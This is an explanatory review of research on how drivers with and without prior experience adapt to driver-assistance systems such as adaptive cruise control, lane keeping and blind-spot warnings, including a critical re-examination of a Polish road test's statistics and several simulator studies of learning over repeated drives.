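# Driving experience and adaptation to driver-assistance systems: novice and experienced drivers compared

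## Driver assistance, monitoring and the two kinds of experience

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) warns the driver or does part of the steering, braking or accelerating, while the driver stays responsible for the car. Anyone who starts to drive with one has to learn what it does, where it stops working, and how much attention the road still needs. Researchers call this process adaptation. A common claim is that experienced drivers adapt faster than inexperienced ones and feel comfortable sooner.

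The claim can mean two different things, depending on whether "experience" refers to driving or to using the system. Suppose two people drive the same model of car on the same motorway with adaptive cruise control switched on, so that the car keeps its own distance from the vehicle in front. One has driven for twenty years but has never used such a system. The other passed the test six months ago and learned in a car that has it. In the slow lane, a lorry is closing on a slower one. The first driver can probably tell that the faster lorry is about to pull out, but does not know how late or how hard the car will brake when it does. The second driver has felt the car brake for other vehicles many times, but may not expect the lorry to pull out.

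Driving experience is practice in driving, which researchers measure in years of holding a licence or in distance driven. System experience is practice in using a given assistance system, or one like it. A driver can have one without the other, but the literature does not always separate them. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) combine the two when they review earlier work, reporting that drivers experienced in either general driving or the use of assistance took back control from an automated car better than novices did. That may well be true of both groups, but it gives little help in deciding whether a new driver needs more hours on the road or more hours with the system.

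The word "novice" also varies in meaning. *Analysis of coping capacities and cognitive biases of novice drivers* uses it for anyone with less than three years of driving, whereas a novice in a study of system experience may have held a licence for decades. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that neither hours nor kilometres capture experience with an automated system, and that researchers should count the different situations in which a driver has seen it work. They give the example of a driver whose car has held its lane through many wide motorway bends, and who has therefore learned only how the system handles bends of that kind.

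### What the systems do and what they leave to the driver

Three systems appear often in this research. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver still steers and has to brake when the sensors miss something. Lane keeping assist (LKA) steers to keep the car in its lane. Blind spot detection (BSD) warns of a vehicle beside or behind the car that the mirrors do not show. The driver does everything else, including deciding whether to stay in lane.

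NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers from the US road safety regulator, uses "lane keeping assistance" for a system that nudges the car back when it drifts towards the lane marking. It calls continuous steering down the middle of the lane "lane centering". Researchers often use the terms more loosely. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) uses "lane keeping assistance" for steering that keeps the car in its lane throughout. The difference matters because a driver has to keep steering with a corrective system but may stop steering with a continuous one.

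The National Safety Council's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* groups BSD with technologies that inform the driver and rely on the driver to react, and ACC and LKA with those that perform part of the driving task. Drivers therefore have to learn different things to use them. Someone new to BSD has to notice a small light and trust it, while someone new to ACC has to resist years of habit by keeping a foot off the brake, and also know when to brake.

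SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the standard classification of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) does not count warnings as automation, because they neither automate any of the driving nor change the driver's role. ACC or LKA alone is Level 1. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time.

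The important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3, because it determines who must watch the road. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the SAE levels, tells the Level 2 driver: "You must constantly supervise these support features". The person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is not driving while the system is on, and may look away. But the system works only under set conditions, and when it reaches the limits of those conditions it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control.

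The levels describe what the driver remains responsible for, not how much the car can do. In November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced German approval for a system that changes lanes, turns at junctions, and stops and pulls away at traffic lights along a whole navigation route (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). It is a Level 2 system, and the driver remains responsible throughout. PAVE's example of Level 3, a "traffic jam chauffeur", does far less but releases the driver from watching. According to NHTSA, American consumers cannot buy a car at Level 3 or above. For most drivers, then, a more capable car means longer periods in which their only task is to watch.

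### Watching, understanding and trusting

That remaining job is called monitoring, which means continuously watching the road, other road users and the system's own behaviour. A driver using ACC who sees brake lights ahead and checks that the car is slowing is monitoring. The job can include watching for every hazard, as in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. The researchers told the 48 drivers that the simulated car would hold its lane and speed but could not detect or respond to any hazard. If a pedestrian stepped out of a side alley, the driver had to see them and act.

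Good monitoring supports situation awareness. The usual definition of the term comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, and *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* lists its three parts as perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a driver perceives brake lights three cars ahead, understands that a queue is forming, and expects the car directly in front to brake next. A driver can see the brake lights but fail to understand what they mean or predict what will happen next. Researchers call a driver "out of the loop" when automation controls the car and the driver also monitors poorly. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* links this state with reduced situation awareness and poor performance after a takeover request.

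A driver's expectations of the car depend on a mental model, the driver's understanding of what a system does and where it fails. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) recounts a fatal 2016 crash in the United States, based on an interview with the psychologist George Nasser. A Tesla's Autopilot was active for 37 minutes, and the driver had hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The system failed to detect a truck crossing the car's path, and the driver did not step in. Nasser attributes this to an incomplete understanding of the system's limits.

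Trust is related to the mental model but distinct from it. Walker and colleagues use the most common definition, by John Lee and Katrina See, in which trust is the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Drivers trust a reliable ACC too little if they always brake just before it would, and too much if they read messages while it follows a van. The aim is what researchers call calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the system can do in the situation at hand.

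Behavioural adaptation, finally, is a change in driving habits that follows the introduction of a system, whether intended or not. The classic OECD definition from 1990 is narrower and covers only changes that those who introduced the system did not intend. In *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) give the old example of anti-lock brakes. After the brakes were introduced, drivers who had them followed the car in front more closely, which cancelled some of the extra safety. A driver can therefore adapt to a system quickly, in the sense of getting used to it, and also adapt badly, in the sense of acquiring worse habits.

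### What "adaptation" measures

Studies that report on adaptation may have measured any of six things:

- comfort, or how soon and how strongly drivers report feeling at ease with the system on;
- trust, which questionnaires also measure, although reliance on the system gives an indirect sign of it;
- correct knowledge, meaning how well the driver's mental model matches the system;
- gaze, or where the driver looks and for how long;
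- reaction time, from the appearance of a hazard or a takeover request to the driver's first response;
- quality of control, which covers everything after that response: steady steering, the distance left to other vehicles, and whether there is a collision.

A Polish road test counted drivers as adapted once they felt comfortable. Comfort is reasonable to measure, but the result is not evidence about braking.

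Drivers' comfort with a system and their knowledge of its limits diverge mostly because they depend on different things. Drivers need only an absence of unpleasant surprises to feel comfortable, and a smooth system on an easy road provides that whether or not they understand it. They learn the system's limits by encountering them, or by reading about them and remembering. Walker and colleagues note that limits drivers have read about but never encountered tend to drop out of their mental models. Months of trouble-free driving can therefore make drivers more relaxed but less aware of the system's limits.

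In the Macquarie University experiment that Downes describes, drivers covered about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation rated their own situation awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true both of foreseeable hazards, such as a car with its indicators on, and of sudden ones, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign.

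Gaze is a more objective measure of supervision, but it can also mislead. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the object. The researchers conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they needed to act.

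Experience also changes some of the remaining outcomes but not others. In the earlier studies that Schnebelen and colleagues review, experienced drivers took back control no sooner than novices, but controlled the car better afterwards. In a road study of a prototype Level 3 car by Barbara Metz and others, which Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios summarise, repeated drives gave people more accurate mental models and a stronger sense of safety, but no more trust overall. The lack of added trust is not obviously a failure, because someone who has just learned where a system fails has a good reason not to trust it more.

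### Age and experience

Age is the main confound in comparisons of novice and experienced drivers. Most novices are young, so the experienced group is usually older, and any difference between the groups may come from age rather than experience.

Separating age from experience matters because they seem to affect different parts of driving. According to *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage*, skill depends mainly on experience, while the decision to take risks has more to do with age. If young novices look at their phones more than older drivers do while ACC is on, the cause may be their age. More practice would then change little, though growing older might change a lot. Age could also hide a benefit of long experience, because some studies find that older drivers react more slowly than younger ones, though others do not.

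Researchers can separate the effects of age and experience by comparing people of the same age with different amounts of practice, or people who began to drive at different ages. Such studies of ordinary driving suggest that both matter. *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* reports independent effects of age and experience on crash risk, with some evidence that experience has the larger effect. Risk falls steeply in the first months of solo driving, whatever age the driver starts, which strongly suggests that practice reduces risk in a way that growing older does not. These findings concern crashes in general, however, not the use of driver assistance.

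Schnebelen and colleagues tested this more directly for automated cars. In their simulator, 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 had eight seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle while faster traffic came up beside them; 63 succeeded and 50 collided with something. The researchers then tried to predict who would succeed from fifteen measures, including age, years of licence and kilometres driven per year. Their best model classified about 71% of drivers correctly. It included annual distance and four scores from tests of memory, coordination and self-control, but not age or years of licence.

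This is useful, though limited, evidence that regular practice matters more than how long a driver has held a licence. Every participant had held a licence for at least two years, so the result may not hold for people in their first months of driving. Drivers who cover long distances may also differ from other drivers in unmeasured ways.

System experience is also confounded, though this gets less attention. People who own a car with ACC and use it daily presumably like it, so they may differ from people who have never tried it in taste, and perhaps income, as well as practice. Researchers can solve this problem by randomly assigning people to practice with the system, but they cannot randomly assign twenty years of driving.

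### Simulators, test drives and everyday driving

The type of study limits what it can show. In a simulator, researchers can put every driver through the same emergency and make the automation fail without hurting anyone, so simulators are well suited to measuring reaction time and quality of control. Simulators vary widely. Lee and colleagues seated their drivers in a real Jaguar inside a moving dome, whereas Schnebelen and colleagues used a gaming wheel and pedals in front of three screens. In both studies, the drivers knew that a crash would have no real consequences. Lee and colleagues also told drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible. This was sensible for the experiment, but it means the results cannot show when drivers would have chosen to use the automation.

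Test drives use a real car, and on a closed track researchers can still stage a conflict, as Victor and colleagues did. Staging one on a public road would be unethical, and an observer in the passenger seat may make people drive more carefully than usual. Reports of comfort and trust are more informative from public roads than from a simulator because the traffic is real. Researchers can learn little about emergencies from these drives, and nothing about habits from a single drive.

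Naturalistic studies record people's everyday driving over weeks or months, without instructions, so they are well suited to studying habits. However, the drivers choose when to switch a system on. If they use it mainly on quiet motorways, comparing driving with and without it partly means comparing different roads. Serious conflicts are also rare, so even a long recording may contain few of them.

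Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios observe that most research on behavioural adaptation has used simulators, and that evidence on how particular habits change in real conditions remains limited, so they interviewed sixty Australian drivers by telephone. Interviews can reveal reasons that cameras cannot record, but they depend on drivers noticing changes in their own driving, and the Macquarie result suggests that drivers may be poor judges of those changes.

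## A Polish road test of how fast drivers become comfortable

Researchers at the Motor Transport Institute in Poland studied how quickly drivers adapt to assistance systems on an expressway in normal traffic. They compared 22 drivers who had used such systems before with 19 who had not, and published the results in 2021. They concluded that experienced drivers adapt faster to new assistance systems. "Experienced" here refers to previous use of driver assistance. Almost all 41 participants were experienced drivers in the ordinary sense. They were aged 30 to 70 and had held a licence for 21 years on average, and 38 of them drove every day.

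### What the drivers did and what they rated

Before the test, a researcher explained the procedure and the systems to each driver, who then took a short practice drive on an access road. On the expressway, an observer in the car told the driver when to accelerate, brake or change lanes. Each drive included ten manoeuvres: four with LKA, three with ACC and three with BSD. The researchers used five car models from different makers.

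After every manoeuvre, the driver rated comfort and safety from 1 to 5. The observer filled in a form based on these ratings, the driver's remarks and the observer's own impressions. At the end of the drive, the driver completed a second questionnaire about how difficult each system was to operate, how much they trusted it and how easily they had adapted to it. The researchers defined adaptation as the time a driver needed to feel comfortable using the system.

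The "speed of adaptation" in this study is each driver's own judgement, made after the drive, of how soon the unease had gone. Drivers rated their adaptation from 1 (the greatest problems) to 5 (the greatest ease), and the study did not time it.

### Results by system

The differences between the two groups varied by system and by question. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, and the Polish team called values slightly above that a trend.

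| Rating | LKA | ACC | BSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of adaptation | Earlier users faster (p = 0.001) | Earlier users slightly faster (p = 0.066) | Earlier users faster (p = 0.003) |
| Trust | No significant difference | Newcomers slightly higher (p = 0.063) | Earlier users higher (p = 0.046) |
| Ease of operation | No significant difference | No significant difference | Earlier users found it easier (p = 0.024) |
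| Comfort after each manoeuvre | Earlier users higher in one of four trials (p = 0.039) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In 78.4% of drives with ACC, people felt comfortable at once or shortly after switching it on, so earlier use could help only a little. ACC was also the system drivers trusted most. FIA's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), a study for the international federation of motoring clubs, likewise reports high trust in ACC and less satisfying results for LKA.

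Newcomers to ACC tended to trust it more than earlier users did, even though they took slightly longer to feel comfortable with it. Neither difference is statistically significant, so both may be due to chance. If the difference in trust is real, the researchers suggest that newcomers are fascinated by a car that brakes and accelerates by itself. Earlier users may also have seen ACC brake late or miss something.

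Drivers found BSD the hardest system to trust. The researchers attributed this partly to habit, since drivers check their mirrors before changing lanes whether or not a warning light is on. Drivers who had used BSD before trusted it more and adapted to it faster, which is consistent with people needing time to rely on a warning that duplicates a check they already make.

The ratings after each manoeuvre fit less well with the idea that newcomers took longer to feel at ease. If they did, they should have reported less comfort than earlier users at the start and then caught up, but the groups did not differ significantly in the first trial of any system. The only significant difference was in the third LKA trial, and with ten separate comparisons there is roughly a 40% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck alone. Newcomers may have settled within the first manoeuvre, before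 they gave their first rating. Or they may have felt much the same as the others while driving, and described themselves as slower afterwards because they knew that the systems were new to them.

### Which kind of experience the test compared

The test had no group of novice drivers, so it gives evidence about experience with assistance systems and almost none about driving experience. Confusingly, the researchers write "experienced drivers" throughout, and "skilled drivers" in one place, to mean people who have used assistance before.

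Sampling experienced drivers helps isolate the effect of experience with the system. Drivers who were new to LKA but had driven for decades were presumably not also struggling with traffic, so their unease probably came from the system. But we can't infer from their results how an eighteen-year-old would adapt. A new driver might adapt more slowly, because they have less attention to spare for an unfamiliar warning, or more quickly, because they have fewer habits to give up.

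The researchers also recorded only whether participants had experience with the systems. Nearly 90% of the participants had no assistance systems in their own cars, so most of the 22 earlier users must have used them elsewhere and may have had little practice. A yes-or-no measure also leaves out the variety of situations, which Walker and colleagues want researchers to count, and the order and perceived quality of use, which TUM's *Trust in automated driving systems* stresses.

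The researchers argue that slight practice made a difference because it taught drivers what the system was for. The systems in the test cars did not necessarily work in the same way as those the drivers had used before, so skill with particular buttons would not have carried over, but knowing that LKA moves the steering wheel, and why, would have. The difficulty ratings give this some support, because earlier users found LKA no easier to operate than newcomers did but still reported adapting to it faster.

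About 80% of the participants, some 33 people, said beforehand that they knew what the systems were and how they worked, so at least 11 of the 19 newcomers must have been among them. The newcomers had also just heard the researcher's explanation. If knowing how a system works were all that mattered, they should have adapted about as fast as the earlier users. More likely, a description does not fully replace having felt the wheel move at least once. The researchers did not test knowledge and practice separately, so their data cannot confirm this.

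### Age

The researchers found no significant difference between age groups in how fast drivers adapted to any of the three systems. They compared 14 people in their thirties, 16 aged 40 to 54 and 11 aged 55 or over. They concluded that adaptation depends on experience with the systems, not on age.

The second half of that conclusion goes too far. With groups this small, the test was likely to detect only a large difference, and it included nobody under 30. In other ratings, older drivers reported less comfort in two of the four LKA trials, and the age groups differed in how difficult they found ACC. The researchers say older drivers found ACC harder, but the difficulty rating correlated positively with age, and on the scale they describe, a higher number meant easier. Either they reversed the scale for the analysis or older drivers found ACC easier.

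The institute has since described the effect of age differently. TVP Info's *Kierowcy w Polsce nie potrafią używać nowych systemów w samochodach*, a news article on drivers' trouble with the new systems, reports the institute's view that young drivers adapt faster to new technology. *A methodological framework for evaluating ADAS training for older drivers* (Pełka and Rodak, 2026), also from the institute, starts from the premise that older drivers often face barriers in adopting assistance systems. Neither statement refutes the road test, which is itself too small to refute them.

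### Checking the lane keeping result

The LKA result is the strongest in the study, but its figures are inconsistent. The researchers compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which suits ratings from 1 to 5 because it uses only their order and does not assume that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

The test produces a number called U, which StatsDirect's *Mann-Whitney U Test* defines as the number of times observations in one sample come before observations in the other when all are ranked together. Pairing each of the 19 newcomers with each of the 22 earlier users gives 19 × 22 = 418 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the earlier user gave the higher rating, plus half the number of ties. If earlier use made no difference, U would average half of 418, or 209.

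Chance alone will move U some way from 209. The teaching notes of statstutor, a statistics support site for students, give its standard deviation as √(n₁n₂(N + 1)/12), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and N is their sum. Here that is √(19 × 22 × 42/12), or about 38.2. The Z value states how many standard deviations U lies from its average:

Z = (U − 209)/38.2

A Z beyond 1.96 in either direction gives a p-value below 0.05.

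For adaptation to LKA, the researchers report U = 275.5, Z = −3.433 and p = 0.001. But a U of 275.5 gives Z = (275.5 − 209)/38.2 = 1.74, and a p-value of about 0.08. The sign of Z depends only on which group's wins one counts, but the reported Z is also about twice as large as it should be for this U. On these figures, with 41 drivers answering once each, the LKA difference would not have been significant.

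Ties cannot explain the difference between 1.74 and 3.43. They are common when 41 people choose among five ratings, and they reduce the standard deviation, but they would have to reduce it to about 19.4 to produce 3.43. Under the correction that statstutor gives, that requires at least 38 of the 41 drivers to choose the same rating. The other three could then move U by no more than 33 from its average, and the reported value is 66.5 away.

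The likely explanation is that the researchers counted drives rather than drivers. Some of their percentages support this. For example, they report that drivers had little confidence in BSD in 17.3% of trips, but no number of answers out of a total of 41 or fewer gives that percentage. The smallest total that does is 52, with nine answers. Some people probably drove more than one of the five cars and filled in a questionnaire after each, and the analysis treated every questionnaire as if it came from a different person.

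The BSD figures do not fit groups of 19 and 22 either, but in the opposite direction. A U of 60 would give a Z of −3.9, which is further from zero than the −2.938 the researchers report. Fewer people may have answered, or the researchers may have divided the answers into unequal groups based on experience with BSD in particular. For ACC, the calculated Z of −1.92 is close to the −1.835 in the paper.

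### What repeated drives do to the p-value

The Mann–Whitney test assumes that the answers within each group are independent of one another. Two answers from the same driver usually are not, because someone who is nervous in one car will probably be nervous in the next. Treating such answers as independent inflates the sample size and produces more false positives, according to *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*. If the Polish researchers made this mistake, it is a common one. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

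For example, suppose 41 drivers answer once each and U comes out at 275.5, so that p is about 0.08. Each driver then drives a second car and gives the same rating. If the researchers enter the results as 82 separate drivers, Z rises from 1.74 to 2.47 and p falls to about 0.013, even though they have learned nothing new about how the two groups differ.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much to adjust the real result. If every driver had given two identical answers about LKA, the reported Z of −3.433 would shrink to about −2.4 and p would rise to about 0.015. With three identical answers each, p would be close to 0.05. Real drivers would not answer identically about different cars, so the proper correction is probably smaller. The LKA difference may well be real, but a p-value of 0.001 makes it look more certain than it is.

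*Accurate and efficient P-values for rank-based independence tests with clustered data* describes a family of rank tests that allow for several answers from one person. Answers may be correlated within a cluster (here, a driver), but the clusters must be independent. Anyone with the original questionnaires could run such a test.

### Comfort as a measure of adaptation

If the difference is real, earlier users became comfortable sooner. In *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*, Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers define comfort in many ways, some as a pleasant state and others as the absence of distress, and often use the term interchangeably with trust and perceived safety. A Polish driver who gave LKA a 5 may have meant that it was pleasant, that it seemed safe, or just that nothing alarming had happened.

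Self-reports of this kind can also be a poor guide to what drivers do. In *How Long Does It Take to Relax?*, Omozik, Yang and colleagues put people in a car on a motorway near Munich while a hidden driver imitated Level 3 automation. The 27 participants they analysed said afterwards that they had needed a little over six minutes on average to get used to the system. People who had used driver assistance before reported a shorter time (correlation −0.448), and age had no effect on behaviour. So far, these findings agree with the Polish test.

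Omozik and colleagues also used cameras in the car to note when each person sat back, when they took their longest glance away from the road, and when they first picked up a phone or a newspaper. None of these times correlated significantly with the time people gave in the interview. For sitting back, the correlation was 0.002. People who had used assistance before had a more relaxed posture at the very start, but men in the sample were far more likely than women to have used it, so the researchers could not separate the two influences. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, by Petkac, Sato and colleagues, describes a similar mismatch between questionnaires and behaviour in a simulator.

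The Polish drivers rated the systems easy or very easy to use, but the researchers saw that many found it awkward to activate ACC when they had to do so during the drive.

A relaxed driver is also a greater worry with ACC or LKA than at Level 3. Some of the Polish drivers worried that full confidence in the systems could make them less alert. In the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, survey participants became more comfortable with not monitoring Level 2 automation closely as they gained experience. It is good for drivers to become comfortable quickly if they keep watching the road. The Polish test did not measure whether they kept watching or how soon they would have braked. Larsson and colleagues measured how soon drivers braked in a simulator, comparing people who had used ACC before with first-time users.

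### Other limits, and what the road test did well

The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the 22 earlier users may have been more at ease with such technology to begin with. *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026) supports this possibility. Its 28 participants sat through automated drives in a simulator twice, a year apart, and pressed a lever whenever they felt uneasy. Those who were uneasy the first time tended to be uneasy the second time, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.82, and those who trusted automation more at the outset reported less discomfort.

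The earlier users in Poland might therefore have adapted faster even without their earlier use. The Polish researchers do not report age, sex or annual distance driven separately for the two groups, so readers cannot check how similar the groups were.

All the participants drove in easy conditions, between 10 am and 2 pm on a good road, with an observer present and no unpredictable situations in the planned scenarios. Instruction just before the drive probably narrowed the gap between the groups, since it taught newcomers some of what earlier users already knew. People who discover LKA only when it first moves the steering wheel of their new car may differ more from earlier users than the newcomers in this test did. The researchers warn that taking part in an experiment may have affected the answers, and that attitudes could change with daily use.

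Despite these limits, the test put drivers in real traffic with real systems that sometimes failed. The researchers report that drivers felt great discomfort and a loss of security when a system did not work, which people in a simulator might not feel so strongly. Using five car models is also a strength, because a difference that appeared in only one model might have reflected the quirks of one manufacturer's steering. However, the paper does not show how the researchers matched drivers to cars. Earlier users had mostly learned on a different car, and they still reported settling in faster with LKA and BSD.

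That makes it plausible that a first encounter with one maker's system helps a driver feel at ease with another's. The researchers recommend that driver training cover assistance systems. Their results also give some support to a short supervised drive for anyone new to these systems, including people who have driven for twenty years.

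## How drivers learn a new system over sessions and months

The Polish test recorded how comfortable drivers felt. Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren (2014), in *Learning from experience*, measured how soon drivers responded when another car cut in front of them. Of the 31 drivers in their simulator, 21 had used ACC before and 10 had not. The researchers compared each group's responses when driving without assistance, with ACC, and with ACC plus automatic steering.

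Both groups responded later with assistance than without it, but the delay was significantly shorter for drivers who were used to ACC. Automatic steering made no further difference to either group.

Cars cutting in are difficult for ACC because it detects them late. Larsson's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Automation and the nature of driving*, cites an estimate by the engineer Hermann Winner that ACC detects a cut-in about two seconds later than a human driver does. The driver can see the other car drifting across before it reaches the lane marking, while the system must first identify which vehicle is in its path. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 61 metres in two seconds. If the gap ahead is very short, ACC may briefly accelerate before it detects the new vehicle.

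This helps explain the difference between the groups. A first-time user who sees the other car coming across may wait for ACC to brake, and lose time before realizing that it hasn't. A regular user knows from repeated experience that ACC will brake late, if at all. Larsson and colleagues conclude that drivers learn ACC's limits, and how to respond to a possible hazard, by using it.

One advantage of this comparison over the Polish one is that the researchers measured the delay against unassisted driving, so generally quick reactions alone would not have put a group ahead. But the participants had still decided for themselves, before the experiment, whether to use ACC, and ten newcomers are too few to estimate the size of the benefit reliably.

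The delay also may not fully carry over to real roads. In the same thesis, Larsson analysed recordings from a field test and found that drivers responded to cut-ins sooner with ACC on than with it off, the reverse of the simulator result. Drivers on real roads may reserve ACC for traffic in which they can easily see what others are about to do, and they risk much more by responding late.

### The learning curve

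Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, studied fifteen drivers who had never used ACC. The drivers read about the system in the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months in a car that had it. Their learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning, under which practice brings large gains at first and smaller ones later.

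In its simplest form the law is

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

where T(n) is the time a person needs for a task on the nth attempt, and b is a positive number that is larger for faster learners. Suppose a driver needs 10 seconds to set the speed and following distance on the first drive, and b is 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) The same task takes 7.1 seconds on the second drive, 5 on the fourth, 4.5 on the fifth and 3.2 on the tenth. The first five drives bring about four-fifths of the improvement that the driver makes in ten. Every doubling of practice cuts the time by the same 29%, but the first doubling takes one more drive and the step from five drives to ten takes five.

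Trust rises with practice instead of falling, so T has to stand for the gap between a driver's current trust and the level at which it will eventually settle. If that gap is one point after the first drive, then with the same b it will be half a point after the fourth.

Beggiato and colleagues found that all three processes levelled off after the fifth drive, or 185 km and three and a half hours of driving. A power curve never becomes completely flat, so this means only that the later changes were too small to detect among fifteen people. Trust settled at a fairly high level and did not fall during the remaining drives.

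The 185 km figure cannot be generalised to all drivers. The drivers covered the same roads each time, so by the fifth drive they had probably met most of the situations on that route, and they might have had more to learn on a new one. Walker and colleagues criticise hours and kilometres as measures of experience for this reason. The drivers had also all read the manual, and the learning curve might have looked quite different if they hadn't.

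Drivers also change how they use a system as they gain experience with it. In *Use of adaptive cruise control functions on motorways and urban roads*, fifteen participants drove a car with stop-and-go ACC over the same course nine times. With experience, they changed how much they used ACC and, on urban roads, how often they selected the shortest following distance. The following distance affects safety because it determines how long the driver has to step in when the system misses something.

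### Four sessions with speed control, lane keeping or both

Drivers who respond late to a hazard while using a new system may not yet understand it, in which case more practice should help. Or they may have begun to rely on it and stopped paying attention, a harmful behavioural adaptation that more practice should make worse. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations by testing only first-time users.

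The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) tested 48 drivers in four simulator sessions over about two weeks, each on an 18.5-mile loop of highway. Equal groups drove with no assistance, with lane-keeping assistance (LKA), with cooperative adaptive cruise control (ACC), or with both systems. Cooperative ACC exchanges data with other vehicles so that it can follow them more closely. The simulated version kept a gap of half a second, or about nine metres at 40 mph. The corrective LKA vibrated the seat when the car came near the edge of its lane, and steered gently back once the car had crossed the line.

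In routine driving, speed varied less with cooperative ACC in the second and third sessions, as expected when the car is holding the speed. Drivers with LKA also tended to stay nearer the middle of the lane, although this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.081).

In the first session, all four groups spent about the same share of the time looking through the windscreen. Over the following sessions, the drivers with cooperative ACC came to look at the road more than those without it, who spent more time looking inside the car. The researchers suggest that people who trusted the car to hold its speed no longer needed to keep checking the speedometer. However, the crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments showed that drivers can look straight at an obstacle and still fail to act.

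The unexpected events came in the first and fourth sessions. Drivers had passed deer standing by the road and men loading a barrel onto a truck. In one of the two sessions a deer ran into the road, and in the other the barrel rolled across it. Drivers who neither slowed nor steered would hit the deer or the barrel.

| Group | Crashed in session 1 | Crashed in session 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
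| LKA | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Cooperative ACC | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Cooperative ACC and LKA | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Of the 48 drivers, 43 crashed in the first session and 37 in the fourth, but the change was not statistically significant. Even if it was real, practice with the systems may not have caused it, because the group without assistance improved exactly as much as the group with cooperative ACC. By the fourth session, drivers who had already hit a deer in the simulator may have been expecting a hazard.

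The events were also too hard to show whether some drivers were better prepared than others, because nearly everyone failed them. Among the drivers who crashed, the average speed at impact was 39.2 mph in the first session and 38.9 mph in the fourth, so most had barely begun to slow down. Drivers with LKA alone were less likely than the rest to brake at all in both sessions (p = 0.030), and the researchers could not explain why. This was one of many comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

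The Federal Highway Administration study found no sign after four sessions that adapting to the systems harmed drivers' responses to emergencies, but its test could have detected only a large effect. The report's conclusion that adaptation did not impair these responses therefore seems optimistic. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not settle which of the two explanations is right.

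They also report that trust did not grow, unlike in Beggiato's road study. But their questionnaire measured how useful and satisfying drivers found the system, which is closer to acceptance than to trust. Also, 28 of the 36 drivers with assistance had crashed in the simulator shortly before filling it in for the last time.

### Learning from failures

In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) had sixteen people who knew little or nothing about adaptive cruise control (ACC) read a short description of it and drive in a simulator four times, about a week apart. The drives included edge cases, which are situations that ACC cannot handle properly.

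The researchers randomly assigned the drivers to two groups. In every drive, one group encountered three common edge cases, such as fog, a line of slow traffic or cyclists in the lane, and two harmless sights, such as a row of billboards. The other group encountered the same common cases, but two rare edge cases instead of the harmless sights. In one rare case, the vehicle ahead suddenly changed lanes to pass a stopped truck, leaving the truck directly in the driver's path. In another, the vehicle ahead straddled two lanes.

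After each drive, participants judged 54 statements about ACC and rated their confidence in each answer. A correct answer given with full agreement and high confidence scored 15 points, while an equally firm wrong answer, such as that ACC can steer the car, lost 30. The larger penalty is sensible for safety, because drivers who are unsure what ACC can do are probably more likely to keep a foot near the brake than drivers who are confidently wrong.

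Scores rose over the four sessions in both groups. Drivers who experienced rare failures averaged 8.1 points, compared with 5.8 for those who experienced only common ones. The common-failures group needed four sessions to reach the level the other group reached after one, according to *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (2023), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the same study. Drivers who experienced rare failures also trusted ACC less and found driving with it more mentally demanding.

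This result calls for caution because participants took the knowledge test only after driving. Nobody knows how the groups compared before the first session, and with eight people in each, much of the early difference could have been there from the start. Participants may also have learned from answering the same 54 questions four times. The group with rare failures met twenty edge cases in all, while the other group met twelve, and Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that the number of failures, not their rarity, may have made the difference.

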